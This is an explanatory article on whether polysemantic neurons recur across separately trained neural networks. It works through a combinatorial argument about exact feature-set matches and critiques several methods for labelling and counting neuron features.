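# Do polysemantic neurons recur across independently trained networks? How the odds change with the number of features per neuron

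## Polysemantic neurons and what it means for one to recur

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons occur in both image classifiers and language models, and they make it harder to work out what a network computes by looking at its parts. A polysemantic neuron recurs if a second network, trained separately, contains a neuron with the same combination of responses. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Zoom In* that different networks learn analogous features. If so, researchers could one day draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. But if neurons combine different features in every network, a catalogue of individual neurons from one network is of little use for the next.

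### Neurons and features

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ turns an input $x$ into the activation

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

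where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. So the activation is a single number, high for some inputs and low or zero for others. A second set of weights, the outgoing ones, determines what effect that number has on later layers.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "car front" or "text in French". A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated ones. "Feature" is hard to define precisely, though. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one that they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. They wanted to exclude properties like "cat plus car", which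 look like mixtures of features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, exclude them by requiring that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. Without some such requirement, one could call "cat face or car front" a feature, and every polysemantic neuron would become monosemantic by definition.

The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined neuron by neuron. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and these three features make up its feature set. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image to maximize the neuron's activation, produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element such as a likeness between headlights and eyes. The same network also has neurons that look monosemantic, including curve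 detectors, each of which responds to curved edges in one orientation.

Neuron 4e:55 is not the only polysemantic neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats", and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers usually find such neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into separate groups. The "maybe" matters because a neuron's feature set is someone's interpretation of those groups and can miss a feature.

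### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons. In an invented example, network A represents six features with four neurons, and each feature activates two of the four.

| Neuron | Feature set in network A |
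|---|---|
| 1 | cat face, car front, cat leg |
| 2 | cat face, dog nose, metal pole |
| 3 | car front, dog nose, clock face |
| 4 | cat leg, metal pole, clock face |

A cat face activates neurons 1 and 2, and no other feature activates that pair. A neuron in the next layer can therefore detect cat faces by adding up neurons 1 and 2 and firing only when both are active. (If each activation is 1, a bias of −1.5 is enough.) Although every neuron in the table is polysemantic, the next layer can still tell the features apart as long as they appear one at a time. If a car front and a dog nose appear together, they activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the next layer wrongly detects a cat face, so superposition is useful when such coincidences are rare.

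Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in small trained networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer. The next layer spreads its signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bereska and Gavves also list noise during training, which can lead a network to spread each feature redundantly over many neurons.

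A network's mixture is the way it distributes its features over its neurons. The table above shows one of many possible mixtures of six features over four neurons.

### What a seed changes

Two separately trained networks may differ in architecture, size and data, among other things. The most similar pairs differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. The seed changed the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, while the architecture, training settings, code and dataset stayed the same. The software shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so each seed produces different sequences as well as a different order.

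Models of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever the seed, apart from two outlying runs, but they agreed less on individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So changing the seed mostly doesn't affect a model's overall competence, but the model may still differ internally. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose models that differ only in seed because they considered this the smallest change, and so the most favourable test for neurons that recur.

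One difference between seeds is empty, namely where in its layer a neuron sits. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that swapping two neurons together with all their weights gives a different list of parameters and exactly the same function. The reason is that the next layer adds up contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If $a_j$ now stands for the outgoing weights of neuron $j$, then for any reordering $\pi$, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out,

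$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The four-neuron network above has 4! = 24 such versions, and a layer of a thousand neurons has 1000!. Training doesn't favor any particular position, so a cat-and-car neuron at position 55 in one network could be anywhere in the layer of another, if it recurs at all. Finding out whether it does requires searching the other network for a match. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron of one model with every neuron of the others, and a GPT2-medium model has 98,304 neurons. Activation size can't identify a match either, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations without changing the network's function. A search can compare which inputs activate each neuron, and how strongly relative to one another.

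### When a single neuron is a definite thing

A search for a partner assumes that the neurons are definite objects in the first place. In some networks they aren't. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a two-layer network without a nonlinear function, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Rotate the middle layer by any rotation matrix $O$ and let the next layer undo the rotation:

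$$W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Suppose the middle layer has two units, one for cats and one for cars. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces a "cat plus car" unit and a "car minus cat" unit without changing the network's output. Whether the network contains a cat-and-car neuron therefore depends on which of infinitely many equivalent descriptions we use, so there is no definite answer to whether that neuron exists or whether it recurs in other networks.

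A nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately removes most of this freedom. In Zhao and colleagues' catalogue of symmetries, a purely linear layer allows any invertible mixing of its units, while a layer with this kind of nonlinear function allows reordering, plus rescaling for the ReLU and sign flips for some other functions. The neurons then form a privileged basis, meaning that their directions are special rather than an arbitrary choice of axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes this special status solely to the form of such functions. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis.

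Brown and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinear function, froze the result, retrained the layers above, and repeated this layer by layer. Even with retraining, accuracy fell about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights. So the axes matter to a network with nonlinear functions, but two networks need not share them. Brown and colleagues found that networks from different starting weights do not converge on one basis, though *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that such networks align better neuron by neuron than they do after a random rotation.

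Word embeddings are the hard case. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, but the positions in that list are arbitrary, so they shouldn't be treated as neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying any invertible matrix to the embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with entirely different positions. *Exploring Polysemantic Universality with Embeddings*, a student project by Williams, lists the words that score highest on each dimension of several embeddings and compares the lists. A model trained on Google News and one built with a different method, GloVe, had no such words in common, while models trained on the same small corpus shared between 56 and 70. Williams concluded that polysemantic combinations are probably not universal and depend on the training data. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because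 the dimensions are arbitrary and the training data differed. Williams also pooled the words from all dimensions of a model, so even the large overlaps don't show that any one dimension matched another.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, re-expressed embeddings in axes chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. Many of these axes have a plain meaning. For example, "ferrari" scores high on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. After reordering, nearly the same axes appeared in separately trained embeddings of seven languages. Axes chosen by variance lined up much less well across the same embeddings, so the difference in recurrence came from the choice of axes.

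Training can favor particular axes even when the architecture treats them as arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the vector that carries information between the layers of a language model. By the same algebra, this vector should have no special axes, but a few dozen of its 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size of each weight separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, supports this explanation by showing that a general rotation of the coordinates affects Adam, though reordering them or flipping their signs does not. None of the three affects plain gradient descent. The problem hardly arises for neurons behind a nonlinear function, so those are the neurons for which it is safe to ask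 about recurrence.

### Four things that "recur" can mean

Even for proper neurons, people who say that something recurs may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Same features: both networks represent the same features, wherever they put them.
2. Shared pair: two particular features sit together on one neuron in both networks.
3. Exact match: both networks contain a neuron with the same whole feature set, nothing missing and nothing added.
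4. Correlated activity: a neuron in one network tends to be active on the same inputs as a neuron in the other.

The different meanings of "recur" are easy to confuse. We can see how much they differ by comparing network A from above with a second invented network, B, in which the cat face and the clock face have traded places.

| Neuron | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat face, car front, cat leg | clock face, car front, cat leg |
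| 2 | cat face, dog nose, metal pole | clock face, dog nose, metal pole |
| 3 | car front, dog nose, clock face | car front, dog nose, cat face |
| 4 | cat leg, metal pole, clock face | cat leg, metal pole, cat face |

Both networks represent the same six features, and a later layer can read them equally well from either. In B, it detects cat faces from neurons 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. But no neuron in B has the same three features as A's neuron 1, which are cat face, car front and cat leg. A's other three neurons have no exact match in B either, however B's neurons are ordered.

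All twelve pairs of features that share a neuron in A also share one in B. For example, cat face and car front share neuron 1 in A and neuron 3 in B, and cat face and cat leg, another of the twelve pairs, share neuron 4 in B. Recurrence is therefore perfect when measured by pairs, but zero when measured by whole feature sets. The neurons overlap only partially, in this case in two features out of three, and a larger feature set has more ways to differ by one feature.

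Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) make the same point in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. In their example, one network puts features 1 and 2 on one neuron and 3 and 4 on the next, while another groups 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. When they trained small networks that differed only in seed, the networks did arrange their shared features differently.

Correlated activity is the easiest of the four to measure and the loosest. Neuron 1 in A and neuron 1 in B both respond to car fronts and cat legs. If the six features are equally common and appear one at a time, the correlation between these neurons is 1/3. If cat faces and clock faces are very rare, the correlation is close to 1, even though the feature sets still differ. Two neurons can also correlate without sharing any feature. Olah and colleagues warn that fur-texture and dog-body detectors would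 be active on many of the same pictures. Neurons that are an exact match may correlate only weakly, since one may respond mainly to cat faces and the other mainly to car fronts.

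## The combinatorial argument that matches become rare

Gurnee and colleagues expected the neurons that recur across networks to be mostly monosemantic. They stated this hypothesis without supporting arguments in the first version of their paper, from January 2024. In the journal version, from June 2024, they included an appendix with two arguments for it.

Two arguments suggest that monosemantic neurons are more likely than polysemantic ones to recur across networks. First, if unrelated features have roughly similar odds of ending up on any given neuron, two separately trained networks are extremely unlikely to both contain a neuron for the same long list of features. A match is more likely for a shorter list, and much more likely for a single feature. Second, the features that matter most to a network's performance tend to get a neuron each. Networks trained on the same data should share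 these features, so the monosemantic neurons of one network should have counterparts in another.

Gurnee and colleagues give the argument from chance in two sentences, without a formula. The formula is easy to write down and shows which assumptions matter.

### The premises

Let k be the number of features on a neuron, F the number of features that each network represents, and m the number of neurons to search in the other network. A neuron's partner is a neuron in the other network with exactly the same feature set. The argument then needs four premises:

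1. Equal odds: every set of k features is equally likely to be the one on a given neuron.
2. Independent networks: knowing the feature sets in one network is no help in guessing those in the other.
3. Exact matches only: two neurons that share four features out of five do not count as partners.
4. Many more sets than neurons: the possible feature sets far outnumber the m neurons.

The equal-odds model assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which is a stronger assumption than the one Gurnee and colleagues made, that single features have similar odds of landing on a neuron. Suppose that 20,000 features always came in 10,000 fixed pairs, such as cat face with car front. Each feature would be as common as any other, but a two-feature neuron would have only 10,000 possible sets instead of about 200 million. If the other network had 98,304 such neurons, about ten of them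 would match it. Anything that favors the same combinations in both networks, even much more weakly than this, makes matches more frequent than the equal-odds model predicts.

Training networks that differ only in seed on the same data doesn't by itself violate the independence premise. If the data made some combinations of features more likely than others, the assumption of equal odds would fail, but each network could still be an independent draw from the same uneven distribution.

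Counting only exact matches is a strict scoring choice, since partial overlap is much more likely. Whether the last premise holds depends on the sizes of F, k and m, so it is best to check it with numbers.

### Counting the sets

The invented network A from earlier has six features, with three on each neuron. Neuron 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. There are 20 ways to choose three features out of six, so a random set of three has a 1/20 chance of matching neuron 1. If the other network has four neurons, the expected number of matches is 4/20, or 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (19/20)⁴, or about 19%. (This ignores the rule that every feature in network A sits on exactly two neurons.) A match is not rare here because the number of possible sets is not far larger than the number of neurons.

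In general, the number of possible sets of size k is

$$\binom{F}{k} = \frac{F!}{k!\,(F-k)!}.$$

Each neuron in the other network has one chance in that number of being a partner, so the expected number of partners is

$$E_k = \frac{m}{\binom{F}{k}},$$

and the probability of at least one partner is

$$P_k = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\binom{F}{k}}\right)^m.$$

When $E_k$ is much smaller than 1, the two counts are almost equal. They differ more when neurons have many partners, because a neuron with five partners adds five to the first count but only one to the second.

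Adding one feature multiplies the number of possible sets by (F − k)/(k + 1). The expected number of partners therefore changes by the inverse factor:

$$\frac{E_{k+1}}{E_k} = \frac{k+1}{F-k}.$$

With F in the thousands and k in single digits, this factor is tiny. It stays below 1 until a neuron responds to about half of all features. Beyond that point, matches become more likely again, and two neurons that each responded to every feature would be certain to match. No one thinks real neurons respond to anywhere near half of all features.

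### With 20,000 features

A search through all of GPT2-medium covers 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so m is 98,304. F has not been counted, and the value of 20,000 used here is a modest assumption. It is smaller than the number of neurons in the whole network but about five times the number in one layer, so if every layer represented most of these features, each would need superposition.

| Features per neuron (k) | Possible sets | Expected partners of one neuron | Matched pairs if every neuron has k features |
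|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 4.9 | 483,000 |
| 2 | 200 million | 0.0005 | 48 |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.007 |
| 4 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Exact matches become unlikely once a neuron has two or three features. A monosemantic neuron has about five partners on average, and a 99% chance of at least one. Adding a second feature cuts the expected number by a factor of 10,000, so a two-feature neuron has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having a partner. A third feature cuts the expected number by a further factor of about 6,700, to 7 in 100 million. With five features, it is 4 in 10¹⁵.

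The last column gives the expected number of exact matches across the whole network. If every neuron in both networks had two features, there would be about 48 matched pairs, even though any particular neuron would almost certainly have no partner. The birthday problem works the same way. In a room of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, but the chance that a particular person shares theirs with someone else is only about 6%. Comparing two copies of GPT2-medium means making 9.7 billion comparisons, so some matches occur by chance at k = 2. Finding one matched pair of two-feature neurons would therefore be no reason to think that training had favored the combination. At k = 3 the expected number of pairs in the whole network is 0.007, so even one confirmed exact match would be strong evidence against equal odds.

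Requiring a match in several networks also removes the coincidental matches at k = 2. Gurnee and colleagues compared each network with four others. Under the equal-odds model, the chance of having a partner in all four is about 6 in 10¹⁴ for a two-feature neuron and 97% for a monosemantic one.

Setting m to the number of neurons in the whole network gives a high estimate of the number of matches. The best matches that Gurnee and colleagues found tended to be at a similar depth in the other network. If partners could occur only in the corresponding layer, with the same 20,000 features still available, m would be 4,096 and every expected number of partners would be 1/24 as large.

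### When neurons in one network depend on each other

Calculating the expected number of partners requires equal odds and independence between the two networks, but the neurons within the second network don't have to be independent of one another. Each has the same small chance of being a partner, and expected values add up however the neurons are related. The formula for the chance of at least one partner also requires the neurons within the second network to be independent, because it multiplies together their m chances of failing to match.

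The feature sets of neurons within a model probably aren't independent. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many near-duplicate neurons they found within single models, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If the neurons of GPT2-medium came in groups of ten with identical feature sets, each set containing one of 20,000 features, the expected number of partners would still be 4.9. But partners would come ten at a time, so the chance of having any would drop from 99% to 39%.

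Dependence between neurons in the second network can also raise the chance of a match. If no two of those neurons had the same feature set, a neuron in the first network could have at most one partner, and the probability of having one would be exactly $E_k$, slightly more than the formula for independent neurons gives. The probability can't be higher than this, because the probability of at least one partner never exceeds the expected number of partners. For two-feature neurons with F = 20,000, the chance is therefore at most 0.0005 however the neurons in the second network depend on each other. Only the figure for monosemantic neurons is sensitive to this dependence.

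The near-duplicates may not exactly match even each other. Gurnee and colleagues found very few pairs with nearly identical weights, and took this as evidence for two of the explanations they had considered. The neurons may be polysemantic, sharing one common feature but having different sets of rarer ones. Or they may estimate the same feature with separate errors, so that together they estimate it more accurately.

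### From rare matches to monosemantic matches

So far, every neuron in the search has had the same number of features. Real networks contain neurons with different numbers of features, and only neurons with the same k can match exactly. If each network has $m_k$ neurons with k features, the expected number of matched pairs among them is $m_k^2/\binom{F}{k}$.

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to support the hypothesis that a neuron that recurs is probably monosemantic. This doesn't quite follow from monosemantic neurons being more likely to recur, because they might be scarce. With F = 20,000 again, if 10% of neurons were monosemantic and the rest had two features each, there would be about 4,800 matching pairs of monosemantic neurons and 39 of two-feature neurons, so nearly all matches would be monosemantic. If only 1% were monosemantic, there would be about 48 monosemantic pairs and 47 two-feature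 pairs, and a recurring neuron would be about as likely to have two features as one.

It is plausible that monosemantic neurons are that rare, since Elhage and colleagues write that clean single-feature neurons seem to be rare in large language models. But if the other 99% of neurons have three features each, the expected number of polysemantic pairs falls to 0.007 and the hypothesis holds again. Requiring a match to appear in all four of the other networks would also make the hypothesis more likely to hold. It is vulnerable when very few neurons are monosemantic and many have two features.

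### With a million features

The number of features might be far larger than 20,000. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) treats the true number as unknown and probably very large. The paper studied two text-embedding models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent activations using a few active units out of many, each ideally standing for one feature. The largest had 131,072 units. On three test hierarchies (word prefixes, places and biological species), autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 units recovered the most features at every level. If F were 131,072 in GPT2-medium, a monosemantic neuron would have 0.75 partners on average and about an even chance of having any.

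With F = 1,000,000, the expected number of partners for a monosemantic neuron is 0.098, so about 91% of monosemantic neurons would have none. The expected number is 2 in 10 million for a neuron with two features and 6 in 10¹³ for one with three. Even if every neuron in both networks had two features, the expected total number of matched pairs would be 0.02.

The conclusion about polysemantic neurons hardly depends on F. The expected number of partners for a two-feature neuron in GPT2-medium reaches one only if the network represents at most 443 features. The limit is 84 for a three-feature neuron and 28 for a five-feature neuron. Any plausible language model represents far more features than that. Matches were fairly common in the invented network because it had only six features.

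How often monosemantic neurons recur depends heavily on F. Polysemantic neurons should still recur less often than monosemantic ones, since a second feature now divides the expected number of partners by 500,000 instead of 10,000. But Gurnee and colleagues also needed monosemantic neurons to recur reasonably often, and the counting argument doesn't show that they do. Once a network represents more features than it has neurons, which superposition makes more likely, the expected number of partners is below 1 even at k = 1. Under equal odds, then, a network with enough features would have almost no recurring neurons of any kind.

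### What importance adds

The argument from importance fills this gap by narrowing the set of features that can have their own neuron. Suppose each network has 10,000 monosemantic neurons, each for a different feature. If each network's features were drawn at random from a million, a monosemantic neuron in one network would have a 1% chance of a match in the other. If they were drawn at random from only the 12,000 most important features, the chance would be 83%. If both networks had monosemantic neurons for exactly the 10,000 most important features, every one of those neurons would have a match, however many other features existed.

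Gurnee and colleagues rely on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues for the idea that important features get their own neurons. In one, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value cleanly takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so the network had room to do this for only 20 features. Each feature counted 80% as much towards the training loss as the one before. When each feature was present 3% of the time, most neurons were monosemantic, and a few highly polysemantic ones handled the less important features. The neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic as the number of polysemantic neurons grew.

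Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a similar pattern algebraically. Their network has to predict a sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer neurons than there are features. They measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, from 0 (the network ignores it) to 1 (it shares with no other feature). The best allocation is

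$$c_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here κ is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when they are usually near zero and occasionally large, and λ is a threshold that depends on how many neurons the network has. The formula applies when κ is above 3. Features with importance λ or more get a full dimension. Those with importance 2λ/(κ − 1) or less get nothing, and those in between share. If κ is 3 or less, the network never shares dimensions and simply keeps the most important features.

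With six features and three neurons, a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a full dimension however sparse the features are. That feature could still be spread over several neurons, because the network outputs the sum of its squared neuron values. This sum is the squared length of a vector, so rotating the vector doesn't change it. The result of Scherlis and colleagues therefore supports the claim that important features get their own dimensions, but the claim that each gets its own neuron also requires a privileged basis, like the one in the absolute-value network.

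The argument also depends on the same features being important in every network. This is plausible when the networks learn from the same data, and some indirect evidence supports it. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five kinds of text and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Their theory predicts that the shared features are the ones prevalent in both kinds of text. However, the autoencoders in each comparison described the same embedding model, so the comparisons don't test whether separately trained networks represent the same features. Prevalence also isn't quite the same as importance, since a rare feature can greatly affect the loss when it occurs.

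The argument from chance depends on features having similar odds of being assigned to neurons, but the argument from importance depends on their having very different odds. Both can hold if importance determines which features get their own neurons and chance distributes the rest. That would hardly affect the numbers for polysemantic neurons. For example, removing the 1,000 most important features from a pool of 20,000 raises the expected number of partners for a two-feature neuron only from 0.00049 to 0.00054.

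Whether important features keep their own neurons depends on how sparse the features are. When Elhage and colleagues made each feature present only 0.1% of the time, every neuron in the absolute-value network became highly polysemantic, including those for the most important features. Many features of language are rarer than that. They give the example of people only slightly known to the public, such as themselves, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Other features, such as punctuation, are far more common, so a real language model may well have some features that keep their own neurons. Where even the important features have to share, importance is no longer a reason to expect any neuron to recur, and the equal-odds model predicts almost no exact matches.

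## How features are counted and a match is scored

Checking whether two neurons match exactly requires listing the features of each, and there is no standard way to do this. Gurnee and colleagues compared activations instead, but two neurons can pass that test even if most of their features differ.

### How the labelling method affects k

In automatic labelling, a program usually sorts a neuron's most activating inputs into groups, and a person or a language model names each group. Researchers often choose the number of groups in advance, in which case it doesn't measure k.

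In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of each neuron's activations, always sorted them by similarity into five groups, and had a language model describe each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic got descriptions that included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, nearly all five descriptions mentioned units of time. This second neuron presumably has one feature, not five, so k depends on how similar two descriptions must be before they count as the same feature. Kopf and colleagues don't set such a limit, and they report the average similarity of the five descriptions instead of a count.

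Low similarity can also come from bad descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of a neuron were often barely more alike than descriptions picked at random. Kopf and colleagues also tested the descriptions by generating new texts from them and checking whether these activated the neuron more than ordinary texts did. The average description scored 0.52 for Llama and 0.65 for GPT-2 XL, where 0.5 is chance. So the Llama neurons may have many unrelated features, or the descriptions may not fit them.

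Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, sort a neuron's examples into two groups and measure how far apart the groups are. This can help show whether a neuron is polysemantic, but it can't distinguish two features from five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it is highly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behavior for both. This causal condition could lower k, because later layers may not use a neuron's response to a feature.

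### The Polysemanticity Index

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) used the data to choose a number of groups from two to five. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons are channels, each applying the same detector at every position in the image. For each channel in two late stages of the network, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They encoded the patches with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, then sorted them into each number of groups and kept the number that separated the groups best.

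Each channel then gets three scores:

- S measures how well separated the groups are.
- Q measures how closely the groups correspond to the image classes in the dataset.
- D measures whether each group has one clearly best name among 1,602 text prompts.

Gupta and Kumar compare each score with 20 randomized versions and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is the chance level. The index is the product of the converted scores:

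$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}.$$

A channel at chance on all three gets about 0.125, and a channel needs to do well on all three to come close to 1. Channel 1680 in the last stage, whose patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage, scored high. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces, scored lower. If we pick one real and one randomized channel, the real one has the higher index 98.7% of the time in the last stage and 94.0% in the stage before it.

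These figures are less impressive than they look because the randomization of S, as described, isn't a test against chance. Gupta and Kumar rotate all of a channel's encoded patches together, which leaves every distance between patches unchanged and so shouldn't change how well the groups separate. It is hard to see how S alone could then distinguish real channels from randomized ones perfectly, as they report. The randomizations for Q and D don't have this problem, and in the last stage Q alone gave 93.4% and D alone gave 87.4%.

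The index is also sensitive to its settings. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of channels correlated with the old one at only 0.42. With 10 patches, the correlation was 0.21. When they changed the text encoder used for D, the new scores also correlated with the old ones at 0.21. In a causal test on ten high-scoring channels, replacing the most activating patch with another from the same group raised the activation, but replacing it with one from the channel's other group lowered it. That drop is unexpected if the channel responds strongly to both groups.

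Most high-scoring channels had two or three groups, but this is weak evidence that k is usually two or three. The method can't return one group or six, and 50 patches could easily miss a feature that activates the channel only moderately.

### Where to put the activation cut-off

Many methods for labelling neurons in image models use only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into several ranges and labelled each range separately. Different ranges of the same neuron could get different labels, and moving the threshold changed the kinds of label produced. A method that uses only the top range will therefore miss some features.

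A low cut-off has the opposite problem of counting too many neurons as polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one labelled concept. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the top neurons in GPT-2 for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%. But two unrelated lists that each contain 30% of the neurons would overlap by about 30% by chance, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be on both lists. Chance matches also become more common with more classes. With 14 unrelated classes, the number in another of the paper's datasets, a neuron would make the top 30% for about four classes by chance, and 95% of neurons would count as polysemantic.

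There may be a limit to how low the cut-off should go, because the weakest activations may not reflect any feature that can be put into words. Kopf and colleagues repeated their labelling on different parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. The best description of each neuron scored 0.85 on average, whether they used the top 1% of activations or the top 25%. With the bottom 25%, it scored 0.69, about the same as descriptions of randomly grouped sentences (0.68).

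### How finely to divide features

A neuron that responds to car fronts has one feature, or two if we count truck fronts and sedan fronts separately. Splitting every feature this way doubles both k and F without changing either network, so it can't change how often neurons recur. But under the equal-odds model, the neuron's expected number of partners falls from 4.9 to 0.0001, because it now counts as a two-feature neuron with F = 40,000.

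The prediction is wrong because the two halves nearly always share a neuron. The argument from chance therefore applies only to unrelated features, and k must be the number of unrelated features. A labelling method that divides features too finely makes neurons look more polysemantic than they are and their recurrence look more surprising than it is.

In language models, written words cause a version of this problem. Consider a neuron that responds to "bank" in both "savings bank" and "river bank". It has two features if only meanings count, but one if the word itself can be a feature. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two distinct meanings and built four kinds of sentence pair:

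| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank", once financial and once by a river |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they compared the activations of a layer's neurons at the chosen word. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word used in two senses produced more similar activations than synonyms did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If neurons mainly represented meanings, synonyms should have produced the more similar activations.

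To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning). A positive ratio means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The neurons respond to the word, but much of this effect may carry over from the input, because the ratio was already 0.71 in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

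For neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. This figure covers only words with several meanings, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are really monosemantic. Correcting for word detectors reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, with between 18% and 36% of their active units responding about equally to both meanings of a word. Using four times as many units made little difference.

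Models that split text in the same way all receive the same written words, so a neuron for the word "bank" could easily turn up in several of them. If researchers mislabel this one-feature neuron as polysemantic, it will look like a combination of unrelated features that recurs against enormous odds.

### What labelling errors do to exact matches

Labels will contain mistakes even when a feature is perfectly defined, and the exact-match rule is very sensitive to them. Suppose a method finds each feature of a neuron with 90% probability, independently of the others. If two neurons each have only one feature, and it is the same one, the chance that both get complete labels is 0.9², or 81%. With two shared features it is 66%, and with five it is 35%. Measured exact matches would therefore become rarer as k grows, even if every polysemantic neuron had a perfect partner in the other network.

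Missing features can also create false matches. If two neurons respond to cat faces, and each responds more weakly to several features that the other doesn't, both will look like cat-face neurons when the cut-off is high enough.

### Correlation when neurons share some features

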